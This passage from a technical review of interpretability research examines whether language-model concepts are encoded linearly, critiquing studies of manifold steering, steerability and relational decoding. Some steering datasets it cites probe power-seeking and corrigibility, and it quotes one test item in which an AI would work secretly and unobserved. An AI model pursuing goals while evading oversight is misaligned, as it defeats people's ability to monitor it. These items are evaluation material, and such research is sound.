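where ρᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is a vector of length 1 that may vary from input to input within a subspace Vᵢ. The ordinary hypothesis is the special case in which each vᵢ is constant.

Like the linear subspace hypothesis, this version is trivially true if a single feature's subspace can be the whole space. Modell and colleagues also expect the features to be sparse and their subspaces to be nearly at right angles, and the strength of the claim depends on these conditions and on the limit on each subspace's dimension. Any seven points fit into six dimensions, so finding the seven weekday averages in a six-dimensional subspace would mean little, but finding them close to a plane is a discovery. The loops are not exactly flat, though. When Modell and colleagues plotted the weekday and month loops from Mistral 7B in three dimensions, they also moved up and down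 in the third.

### A ring or seven points

Infinitely many smooth curves pass through seven points, so any curvature between Tuesday and Wednesday depends on how researchers choose to join them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, joined the seven days' average activations into a ring with a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. When they steered along this ring at a late layer, the model's output changed smoothly. Engels and colleagues had found that mentioning an early hour shifts a day's activation towards the previous day, as if positions between days represented times of day.

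In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the model represents anything in the gaps between days. They fitted the same kind of ring in Llama-3.1-8B but steered at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly in between, which resembles the plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found. The norm of the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 had seven minima, one at each day, and these low regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother change, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment. Since only a few layers remain after layer 28, this smoothness is weak evidence that the model represents anything between two days.

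They reproduced the effect of the time of day, but it was small. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a step of the same length in a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. As prompts became less certain between two days, most activations moved from one day's position towards the centre of the ring, rather than around the ring into the gap between the days.

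In web text, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. So the preceding text mostly shifts the activations for all seven days by the same vector, as the additive formula in *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts. A concept's encoding can therefore be circular and still combine almost additively with the rest of the context.

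These results are evidence against a continuous ring of weekdays, but not against curved encodings in general. Gupta and colleagues point out that there are only seven days, so the weekday concept may be unusually likely to have discrete states.

### Lengths along a manifold

Modell and colleagues propose a theory of how the manifold relates to the concept when the concept varies continuously. They describe a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two, such as years on a timeline or hues on a colour wheel. They assume that each value z has its own unit vector φ(z), and that φ is continuous. A timeline then becomes a curve without crossings, a colour wheel becomes a closed loop, and a set of seven values becomes seven points. This is still a weak claim about linearity, because the assumptions don't limit how much the curve can bend.

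Their second assumption is that for values a short distance d apart, the cosine similarity of the two vectors is g(d²), where g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Since g(0) = 1, the squared distance between nearby vectors is about −2g′(0)d². Adding up many tiny steps gives their theorem:

length on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept

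For example, if a model spaced the 365 days of the year evenly around a circle of radius 1, the factor would be 2π/365, or about 0.017 per day. The theorem explains how distances along a manifold could reflect distances in meaning. But bending a curve doesn't change its length, so we can't use the formula to find how far a single direction will work.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colours and dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, and on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between the year and its position. Recent years were further apart, so distance along the curve was not proportional to the number of years between two dates. When they replaced each year by log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year of GPT-2's release, the differences between these values had a correlation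 of 0.99 with distance along the curve. This result is informative only because the formula is so simple, since one could always get a perfect fit by defining the distance between two years as the length of curve between them.

Part of the bending in their plots comes from scaling every vector to length 1. This puts all the vectors on a sphere, so a straight line that misses the origin becomes an arc of a circle. Such an arc would still lie in a plane, but the curve of years winds through three dimensions.

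Modell and colleagues suggest that bending is useful because it lets linear operations compute more functions of the encoded value. If a model encodes the year z along a straight line, a linear probe can read only affine functions of z. If another coordinate contains z², the probe can also compute (z − 1914)(1918 − z), which is positive only between 1914 and 1918. However, the bend also makes it harder to shift the year by adding a single vector.

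### The path between two beliefs

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a continuous concept for which the correct output is easy to calculate. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. They collected activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100, and found that these activations lay along a smooth but strongly bent curve.

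A set of linear probes told nine means apart with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 did worse the further along the curve it was applied. Linear probes could therefore read the mean at every layer, but only by using more than one direction.

Sarfati and colleagues also tried to steer the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. They took last-layer activations for 300 and added half the difference between the average for 700 and the average for 300. The predicted mean moved to 500, but the distribution became much too wide. Steering along a spline through the averages kept the standard deviation closer to 100.

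This failure is more surprising than it looks. The logarithm of a normal density with mean μ and standard deviation σ is, apart from a constant,

xμ/σ² − x²/(2σ²) − μ²/(2σ²)

The last term is the same for every number x, so it cancels in the softmax. If σ is fixed, the rest depends on μ only through xμ/σ², which is linear in μ. So a model could encode every mean along a straight line in its last layer and still make perfect predictions. For example, averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 would give exactly the distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. If the two activations have similar lengths, the normalisation before the logits would, if anything, make this distribution narrower.

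One possible explanation is that the model's predictions don't follow a normal distribution far from the mean. In a normal distribution with a mean of 300, the log-probability at 700 would be 8 below its peak. Suppose the model's log-probability never falls more than 4 below its peak. The averaged log-probability is then −2 at 300, 500 and 700, and −2.25 at 400 and 600, so the steered distribution is almost flat. In that case, numbers the model hardly ever predicts would account for much of the distortion.

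Sarfati and colleagues describe linear steering as pushing activations off the manifold. But the model can also predict very wide distributions without steering. When they switched the mean of a list from 300 to 700 partway through, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted standard deviation first rose and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. So a wide prediction centred between the two means may be an ordinary state of uncertainty.

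They also tested whether the effects of the mean and the standard deviation on the activation add up. They measured how the activation changes when only one of the two varies, and found that the sum of these changes did not match the activations when both vary. But the formula above contains μ/σ² and 1/σ², so changing the mean has four times the effect on the log-probabilities at σ = 50 as at σ = 100. Even a model whose activations were exactly linear in μ/σ² and 1/σ² would fail this test. As with the Othello pieces, an encoding can look nonlinear because the researcher chose the wrong features.

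### The distortion ratio

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tried to measure the curvature of activation manifolds directly. They used four datasets of multiple-choice questions, about power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down). For each they trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress an activation into a short code z and decode it again. If J is the Jacobian of the decoder, a small change dz in the code moves the decoded activation by ‖J dz‖. Adding up these lengths along a path gives the length of the path, and a search finds the shortest one between two codes. Their distortion ratio is

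length of the shortest path / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

which they computed for 500 random pairs of activations per dataset. They expected ratios close to 1 for a flat space. They found many ratios well above 1, as well as clear differences between the datasets, and concluded that the activation spaces are not linear.

The ratio does not support this conclusion, because its numerator is a length in activation space and its denominator is a length in the space of codes. Suppose the activations lie on a flat plane and the decoder doubles all lengths. Every shortest path is then a straight line, but the ratio is 2 for every pair of points. If the decoder halved all lengths, the ratio would be ½, even though no path can be shorter than the straight line between its ends. Training also pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution, whatever the units of the activations, so multiplying all activations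 by ten would raise the ratio about tenfold without bending the paths.

Ratios that vary between pairs don't show that the set is curved either. A linear decoder that triples lengths in one direction and preserves them in another gives ratios between 1 and 3 even on a flat plane. Raval and colleagues also average over several decoders in a way that makes paths longer where the decoders disagree, so a high ratio can mean that the path crosses a region with little data.

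Dividing by the chord between the two decoded activations would remove the problem with units. That ratio is never below 1, and it equals 1 on a flat plane. A ratio close to 1 would not rule out substantial curvature, though, because the ratio was only 1.04 for the arc along which the tangent turned by 57 degrees. The activations in these datasets may well be curved, but the published ratios cannot show that they are.

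### Steering along a curve

Raval and colleagues also propose Curveball steering, which steers along curved paths. It uses kernel principal component analysis to find principal components of the coordinates together with products of two or three coordinates. The method takes a straight step in the resulting 20-dimensional space and maps the endpoint approximately back to an activation. The path in activation space is usually curved, and its direction and length depend on the starting point. Without the products, the method reduces to steering along ordinary principal components.

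The first comparison of Curveball steering with linear steering used artificial data, with two classes on separate patches of a sphere of radius 10/κ, for κ between 0.1 and 20. The two methods did about equally well for κ below 2. At high curvature, linear steering moved points far from the data, while Curveball steering kept them about three times closer. But raising κ also shrinks the sphere's radius from 100 to 0.5, while the steering strengths stay between 0 and 20. Before a random linear map places the sphere in 512 dimensions, a step of 20 is a tenth of the diameter of the largest sphere and 20 times the diameter of the smallest. Straight steps that long relative to the data would overshoot even if the data were flat. Curveball's inverse map in these experiments also returned a weighted average of the training points, so it could hardly move points away from the data.

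The results on language models were mixed:

| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Corrigibility | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
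| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

The models are Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The percentages are increases in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. The other numbers are increases in a score out of 100 given by a language model judge. Curveball steering did better than linear steering in ten of the sixteen comparisons and worse in five. Its advantage was clearest on the multiple-choice behaviours, but for rudeness in Llama, linear steering was more than three times as effective.

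To explain the gains, Raval and colleagues divided the activations for non-corrigible answers into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. These vectors pointed in quite different directions from one another and from the overall vector. A single displacement is therefore a compromise between clusters, but the encoding of corrigibility isn't necessarily curved. The answers have the labels A and B, in shuffled order. If the clusters separate the two letters, switching to the other answer means going from A to B in one cluster and from B to A in the other. The local vectors would then differ even if corrigibility had a single direction. As this explanation would predict, the clusters were clearer for the multiple-choice behaviours than for the open-ended traits. Computing the vectors separately for each letter would test this explanation.

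Intermediate values are easier to study with images, because a prompt can specify them. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) prompted FLUX.1, a family of text-to-image models, with five ordered attributes, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They generated all five images from the same random noise and recorded what one block of the network added to its activations. They then measured how far each intermediate attribute lay from the line between the two extremes, on a scale where 0 means on the line and 1 means at right angles to it. Every intermediate attribute scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7.

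These deviations are large, since the point midway between the two ends of a half circle scores 0.71. But they don't by themselves show that the attributes lie on a smooth curve. If the five attributes had unrelated directions, all at right angles and equally long, each intermediate one would score 0.87. Butt and colleagues provide better evidence by fitting a curve to the first three attributes and steering beyond them. The extended curve matched the images for the remaining two more closely than an extended straight line did.

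Their method, KANSteer, learns a function e that assigns each activation a single coordinate z, and a curve γ that turns a coordinate back into a point in activation space. To steer by an amount α, it adds

γ(z + α) − γ(z)

to the activation. If γ is a straight line with direction w, this is always αw, which is ordinary steering. If γ bends, the added vector depends on where the activation starts. With linear steering, hair stayed straight and then suddenly became curly, while KANSteer produced wavy hair in between. A sudden switch could also come from a plateau in the response, so it isn't clear evidence of a bent encoding. The learned curve did predict the actual changes in activations better, however. For hair curliness, the average cosine between predicted and actual changes was 0.88 for the curve and 0.20 for the line.

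Butt and colleagues conclude that linearity is "a local approximation". They measured how much of the variation along each learned curve a straight line fails to capture. Over the full range of attributes, this was up to 25% for hair curliness and 14% for facial expression. It shrank over shorter intervals, but that was inevitable because they built the curves from smooth functions. Only the full-range values are an empirical finding, and they describe only the fitted curves. On new images from the fastest version of FLUX.1, the curve left 47% of the variation in the actual changes unexplained, compared with 62% for a straight line.

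## Does one direction work for many inputs?

A curved encoding is one of several reasons a steering vector can succeed on one input and fail on another. Each prompt has its own activation, and the later layers combine it with information from the prompt's other tokens, so each prompt also has its own gradient. Smoothness doesn't make these gradients point in similar directions, as the film-review example showed. If their directions were unrelated, a vector chosen independently of them would raise the output on about half of the prompts and lower it on the rest. If one vector raises the output on nearly all prompts, including prompts not used to choose it, the gradients must have something in common that smoothness does not provide.

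### Forty behaviours

Tan and colleagues, who argued that in-distribution success shows only local linearity, also were the first to report how much the effect of steering varies from prompt to prompt. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, and most datasets covered a single behaviour or opinion. One dataset is about whether a model believes that humans are not watching it. One of its questions quotes the statement "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved" and asks whether the model would say this, with the options (A) No and (B) Yes.

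For each dataset, Tan and colleagues took the mean activation at the answer letter for answers that show the behaviour and subtracted the mean for answers that don't. They multiplied this vector by factors from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5 and added it to the activations of Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each test question and factor, they measured the logit of the letter that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other letter. They then fitted a line to the seven results for each question. The slope of this line is the question's steerability, and a question with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

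Slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable, about as many as one would expect from a random vector. But unrelated gradients would produce a single cluster of slopes around zero. Some of the least steerable datasets had two separate clusters, sometimes with one below zero, which looks more like a hidden variable reversing the vector's effect.

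The answer letter is one such variable. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters, so that (A) was the answer showing the behaviour as often as (B) was, but the vectors still worked much better for one letter than for the other. Which letter worked better differed between datasets. The vectors' effect also depended on whether "Yes" or "No" showed the behaviour. These two factors explained a large part of the variance in slopes in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

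The average slope is b + c when (A) shows the behaviour and b − c when (B) does, where b is the part of the effect that follows the behaviour and c is the part that favours a letter. If b = 0.5 and c = 1, the slopes are 1.5 and −0.5. Their average is positive, but the effect goes the wrong way for the half of the questions where (B) shows the behaviour.

If the response were strictly linear, b would be zero. The logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" would have the same gradient g on every question, so adding v would always change this difference by g·v. That would promote the behaviour when (A) shows it and suppress it equally when (B) does, so no vector could steer more than half of a balanced dataset correctly. A vector that works for both letters needs a gradient that changes sign with the letter, as in the film-review example, where "not" reversed the effect of "good". Success in this test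 is therefore evidence that the later layers combine the direction with information about which letter stands for which answer. One direction can work globally here only if we describe the output as "the answer that shows the behaviour", just as the Othello encoding is linear only in terms of "mine" and "yours".

### The same vector under other prompts

To test a wider range of inputs, Tan and colleagues changed the prompt. For example, they computed a vector with a neutral system prompt and applied it after a user had told the model "You believe you are being watched by humans." They rescaled the vectors to the same length so that only their directions differed.

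Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt were usually easy to steer under the new one. The rank correlation between steerability under the two prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, though, the vectors lost some of their effect under the new prompt, especially in Qwen. The correlations don't measure this loss, because a correlation would be 1 even if every vector lost half of its effect. The vectors transferred better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly, but this relationship was weak, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behaviour and the share of the effect that transferred.

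These results support a global claim for the more steerable behaviours, but only over a range somewhat wider than a single dataset, because the new prompts just added an instruction to the same kind of question. Steering also tended to fail on the same datasets in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between their steerabilities. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The failures are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model's training, but they could be due to either the behaviours or the questions.

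### Agreement between activation differences

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues looked for properties of the activations that predict which behaviours can be steered. They used 36 of these datasets with the same Llama model, computing each vector from 250 pairs of answers and testing it on 500 questions. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions, and on between 3% and 50% of the questions in individual datasets.

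A steering vector is the average of many activation differences, one for each pair of answers. Braun and colleagues measured directional agreement, the cosine similarity between each difference and the average. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer thesis on these experiments, also reports the average length of the differences divided by the length of the steering vector. This ratio was close to 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. The steering vector's length equals the average component of the differences along it, so the inverse of the ratio is the average cosine between the differences and the steering vector, weighted by the length of each difference. A ratio of 2 means an average cosine of 0.5, or an angle of about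 60 degrees, and a ratio of 4 means 0.25, or about 76 degrees. A typical difference therefore points well away from the common direction even in the most steerable datasets. But 500 unrelated differences of equal length would give a ratio of about √500 ≈ 22, so the differences share some direction even in the least steerable datasets.

The thesis concludes that unreliable behaviours are ones that a single direction doesn't approximate well. Low agreement alone doesn't establish this. Suppose that every difference is u + t or u − t, where u is a fixed direction for the behaviour, and t, at right angles to u, is the difference between the letters. With balanced letters the average is exactly u, and the ratio is

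√(1 + ‖t‖²/‖u‖²)

This is 4 when t is 3.9 times as long as u. The behaviour has the same direction on every question, but the measured agreement is low.

Changing the prompts provides a better test of whether agreement matters, and here the results are less encouraging. The thesis compares seven ways of collecting activations. In some of them the model reads an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and the researcher records the activation before any answer letter. These prompts gave much higher agreement. With only 10 pairs, the vector for most datasets already had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all the data. Yet no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others, and each moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way. Agreement therefore predicts which behaviours one can steer, but raising it by changing the prompts did not make steering reliable. (The test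 questions matched the original type of prompt, which may have put the others at a disadvantage.)

Vectors for the same behaviour derived from different types of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but similar average effects. This is possible because, to first order, a vector's effect on a prompt depends only on its component along that prompt's gradient, and two nearly perpendicular vectors can both have a positive component. So a direction that works on most inputs may not be the only direction for the behaviour.

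Braun and colleagues found a second predictor of steerability, the separation between the two classes of activation along the steering vector. They measured it as the distance between the class averages divided by the standard deviation within the classes. The classes hardly overlapped for steerable behaviours but overlapped heavily for the others. In the thesis, a trained linear classifier fully separated the classes even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This was inevitable, because the classifier was trained on 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each, and a plane can separate almost any 1,000 points in that many dimensions, whatever their labels. Testing the classifier on new activations would show whether these behaviours are linearly readable.

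### One matrix for many subjects

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, and no single displacement is likely to turn every country into its capital. Many facts therefore need a more flexible map. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether one matrix can perform such a mapping.

Take the relation "plays the instrument". Let s be the activation for the subject, such as Miles Davis, at a middle layer, and let F(s) be the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues computed the Jacobian Jᵢ of F at eight subjects sᵢ and averaged the eight first-order approximations:

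F(s) ≈ average of [F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

They applied the resulting linear relational embedding to new subjects. Taylor's theorem guarantees each approximation only near its sᵢ, but a new subject is as far from sᵢ as one musician is from another. If F were affine across all musicians, the eight Jacobians would be equal and the prediction would be exact.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an open model, and kept only facts that the model got right. They measured faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the approximation and the full model give the same top token. It was above 60% for almost half of the relations. Only adding a vector did worse, so a matrix is needed for these relations. For other relations, including the one from a company to its CEO, the approximation usually failed even though the model itself answered correctly. They also used the matrices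 in reverse to work out how to edit a subject's activation so that the model gives a different answer. They report that these edits work, which is evidence that the model uses what the matrix describes.

Relations involving word endings may not need the constant term of an affine map. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that for these relations in GPT-J and Llama-7b, the average Jacobian worked nearly as well without the constant.

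Faithfulness is a lenient measure of linearity, since the approximation only has to rank the right token first. Hernandez and colleagues also had to multiply the average Jacobian by a factor β greater than 1, because it underestimated how much the output changes between subjects. An exactly affine F would need no correction. They attribute the underestimate to normalisation, but plateaus would have the same effect, because the slope at each subject would then be smaller than the average slope between subjects.

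Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the test on the newer OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness was 87.5% for countries and their capitals but 7.5% for people and their fathers, and it was again close to the lowest for companies and their CEOs. The capitals figure comes from only 24 countries, including the eight used to compute the Jacobians. They also chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored.

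Some scores are also high partly because the answers vary little. The model's first token for the university a person attended was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always returned "University" would be 59% faithful. A map from first names to genders has only two possible answers. A fair comparison would therefore subtract the score earned by always giving the most common answer.

### Why capitals and not CEOs

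The same network computes capitals and CEOs and is equally differentiable in both cases, so differentiability cannot explain why one relation is close to linear and the other isn't.

Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often subjects and objects, such as "France" and "Paris", occur together in the training data of GPT-J and two OLMo models. They found that relations with a higher average count were much more likely to have a good linear relational embedding. Once the average passed a certain threshold, a good embedding was very likely even early in training. Lee and colleagues give country–capital as an example of a frequent relation and company–CEO as an infrequent one.

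This is a correlation between relations, and frequent relations may differ in other ways. For instance, there are far fewer countries than companies, and country names are more familiar. Retraining a model with particular pairs appearing more or less often would show whether frequency itself makes the difference.

Rohweder and colleagues propose that linearity depends on what the subject's activation already contains. They gave the model a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and averaged Jacobians over other subjects of the same type. They applied this average to each subject's activation and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answer to the actual question, such as France's capital. The ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 across 28 relations, even though the method never used the relation being tested. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left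 out any one type of subject.

This fits the idea that the model attaches the capital to "France" before it has processed the question. But both measures apply averaged Jacobians to the same kinds of subject. If the response is less curved for countries than for people, both will do better on countries, whatever the activations contain. As a check that doesn't use Jacobians, Rohweder and colleagues let the model write freely about each subject. Objects that it mentioned more often also ranked higher by their method, with a correlation of 0.57 across 14 relations.

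### Jacobians averaged over contexts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) averages over contexts of every kind to find what a model is ready to put into words. As Rohweder and colleagues describe the method, it averages the Jacobian from an activation to the output over many varied prompts and output positions, then applies that same matrix to every activation.

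An average of this kind keeps only what the contexts share. In the film-review example, the four gradients averaged to zero, although each was accurate at its own activation. A useful average is therefore evidence of some common structure, but it can still predict poorly in any single context. Comparing the predicted and actual changes in each context would measure this error.

Anthropic reports that the resulting patterns affect what its model Claude does. Once a "France" pattern is active in what Anthropic calls the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. So one representation works for several kinds of question, a global claim that Taylor's theorem doesn't support. But Anthropic also reports that Claude still speaks fluently and recalls simple facts when researchers block the J-space, so the averaged directions cover only part of the model's computation.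 This fits the weak version of the hypothesis better than the strong one.

An averaged Jacobian seems to carry over to some questions much better than others. In Rohweder and colleagues' test with a neutral prompt, it ranked the correct object among its top five tokens for 71% of city-country pairs and 42% of country-capital pairs, but only 3% of country-currency pairs and 1% of person-father pairs. These figures also depend on what the model associates with each subject, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the Jacobians disagree.

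### The cylindrical hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect of steering can vary between inputs even if every concept has a fixed direction. When concept directions overlap, as in superposition, adding one concept also adds some of the others, and the prompt determines which of those matter.

For each prompt, Gao and colleagues draw an axis from the current activation to one that expresses the target concept. A steering vector averaged over many prompts usually points somewhat to the side of this axis. They summarise the sideways part by its position in a plane perpendicular to the axis. The cylinder gets its name from the axis and this plane. The sideways part helps express the concept in some sectors of the plane and hinders it in others. The helpful sectors differ from prompt to prompt,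 and Gao and colleagues argue that one can't predict them from the axis.

To look for this structure, they optimised steering vectors of 20 different lengths for a single prompt, then mapped how the loss varied around the vectors' main direction. In their main example, the loss fell steadily along the axis in one sector and rose in another.

Smoothness alone predicts such sectors. If a step has length r in the plane and makes an angle φ with the part of the gradient that lies there, g, its first-order effect is

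r‖g‖cos φ

This is positive on one half of the plane and negative on the other, so every differentiable response with nonzero g has a helpful half and an unhelpful half. As the steps along the axis grew, the sectors stayed in roughly the same place. This is more informative because Taylor's theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Gao and colleagues also tested 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector, it took a higher steering strength to bring out the concept, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. They see this as confirming the role of the plane. But shrinking part of a vector shortens the whole vector, and under almost any theory a shorter vector would have less effect on both the concept and the text's coherence. Replacing the sideways part with a random one of the same length would be a better control.

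They also compared pairs of prompts with similar axes. If the axis determined the helpful sectors, such pairs should need similar steering strengths. The correlation was −0.034, practically zero. This agrees with the cylindrical hypothesis, but a perfectly linear response with one gradient for all prompts predicts the same result, because the strength needed would then depend only on how far the output starts from the desired value.

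Gao and colleagues cite Bas and Novak, who found that the separation between classes did not consistently predict steering. This is a reason to be cautious about Braun and colleagues' second predictor, which they tested on only one model and one format.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations for a vector's failure make different predictions:

| Explanation | A test | Expected result if it is right |
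|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Swap the letters in the same question | The effect reverses or changes sharply |
| Badly estimated vector | Fit a vector to the outputs on half of the prompts | It works on the other half |
| Several concepts under one label | Compute a separate vector for each group of prompts | Each works on new prompts from its group |
| Curved encoding | Vary the concept in small steps | The best direction turns gradually |
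| Overlapping concepts | Vary the other concepts in the prompt | The effect changes although the target concept's direction doesn't |

A plateau is easier to recognise because a longer vector in the same direction works where a shorter one did almost nothing. A plateau by itself doesn't make a positive effect negative, so it can't explain clearly anti-steerable prompts.

Too little data probably doesn't explain most of the multiple-choice results either. In the thesis, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with vectors from 500 pairs for most datasets. But the difference of means may be the wrong vector to use, however precisely it is estimated. Researchers could check this by computing the gradient on each prompt. If some vector has a positive dot product with nearly all the gradients, including those of new prompts, a common direction exists and the difference of means missed it.

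Tan and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes represent what we call one behaviour as several. Raval and colleagues found separate directions for clusters of non-corrigible answers, which could be an example, unless the answer letters explain these directions.

The failure on CEOs can't come from answer letters, because those prompts have none, but it could come from using only eight Jacobians. A better test would fit an affine map to hundreds of companies, with a penalty on large weights, and apply it to companies left out of the fit. If that map also failed, but the same procedure worked for a frequent relation with as many subjects, the cause would be how the model computes a company's CEO rather than how researchers estimated the map.

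## Why would training produce more linearity than smoothness requires?

Smoothness can't explain why a language model's response is close to linear for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their CEOs. The explanation has to come from training, whether from the text, the loss, the optimiser or the architecture. There are several candidate theories, and each predicts things that could be false even in a perfectly smooth network.

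### From log-odds to a common direction

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) starts from a simple model of text. Each token stands for a different combination of yes-or-no concepts, so "king" stands for royal and male, and "queen" for royal and female. A prompt determines some of the next token's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next token is royal but leaves its gender open.

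The language model in this theory has one final activation λ for each kind of prompt and one unembedding vector γ for each token, so the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are again λ·[γ("queen") − γ("king")].

Now suppose that the log-odds of female over male are the same number for every such prompt and every pair of words that differ only in gender. Write Δ₁ for the difference between "queen" and "king", and Δ₂ for the difference between "woman" and "man". Then λ·Δ₁ and λ·Δ₂ are equal, so

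λ·(Δ₁ − Δ₂) = 0

for every prompt that leaves gender open. Within the subspace that these prompts' activations span, Δ₁ and Δ₂ must therefore be identical. Taylor's theorem implies nothing of the kind. The γ vectors come from a lookup table, so a smooth network could give every pair of words its own gender direction.

The assumption about log-odds is strong. It holds if gender is independent of every other concept, but in real text the odds of "she" over "he" depend on whether the prompt is about a nurse or a bishop. The assumption also applies to words that the prompt rules out. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", both "woman" and "man" should have zero probability, so the text has no ratio for the model to match. For concepts that depend on one another, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the differences lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

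### What gradient descent adds

Jiang and colleagues therefore also look at prompts that settle the concept. If a prompt settles that the next word is female, "king" should have a probability of zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps increasing λ_F·Δ, where λ_F is the activation for a female prompt and Δ is the difference for any pair of words. For a male prompt, with activation λ_M, it keeps decreasing λ_M·Δ. They simplify this part of training to minimising

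exp(−λ_F·Δ) + exp(λ_M·Δ)

for each pair, with both activations fixed. This is the same problem as training a linear classifier with weights Δ to separate λ_F from λ_M. By a known theorem, gradient descent on such a loss turns the weights towards the direction that separates the two points by the widest margin. Every pair of words has the same two points to separate, so all the differences turn towards the same direction. The odds of female over male in open prompts play no part in this.

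For example, let λ_F be (1, 0, 0) and λ_M be (0, 1, 0), and start Δ₁ at (0, 0, 1) and Δ₂ at (0, 0, −1), so that they point in opposite directions. If gradient descent takes very small steps, then after time t the two differences are

(log(1 + t), −log(1 + t), ±1)

Their cosine similarity rises from −1 to 0.84 at t = 10, 0.95 at t = 100 and 0.99 at t = 10,000. It reaches 1 only in the limit.

This common direction depends on which prompts the model trains on. In one simulation with three concepts, every prompt settled the first two together, so the model never trained on prompts that settled one and left the other open. The direction for the second concept then depended on the value of the first, even though the model was no less smooth than the others.

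If training adjusts the activations as well, and all the vectors start out orthogonal and equal in length, the difference λ_F − λ_M also aligns with Δ. Steering vectors and probe weights would then point in the same direction. This prediction is specific to training, because a change of coordinates could break the alignment without changing any of the model's probabilities.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, differences for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 or higher. In LLaMA-2, differences for the same concept were more closely aligned than differences for separate concepts, but much less so than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weaker alignment to the complexity of natural language. Another likely reason is that the theorems cover only part of the training problem and let the model choose a separate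 vector for each kind of prompt, which a real network can't do.

### The final layer and the middle layers

These theorems apply only to the final activation, but Lee and colleagues point out that the clearest evidence of linearity comes from earlier in the network. Probes and steering vectors for sentiment work best in the middle layers, and linear probes for times and places stop improving about halfway through. In a study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, probes and steering vectors were both most effective at layer 15 of 28. Lee and colleagues found nonlinear encodings most often at the last layer in their survey, and they call this mismatch an open problem.

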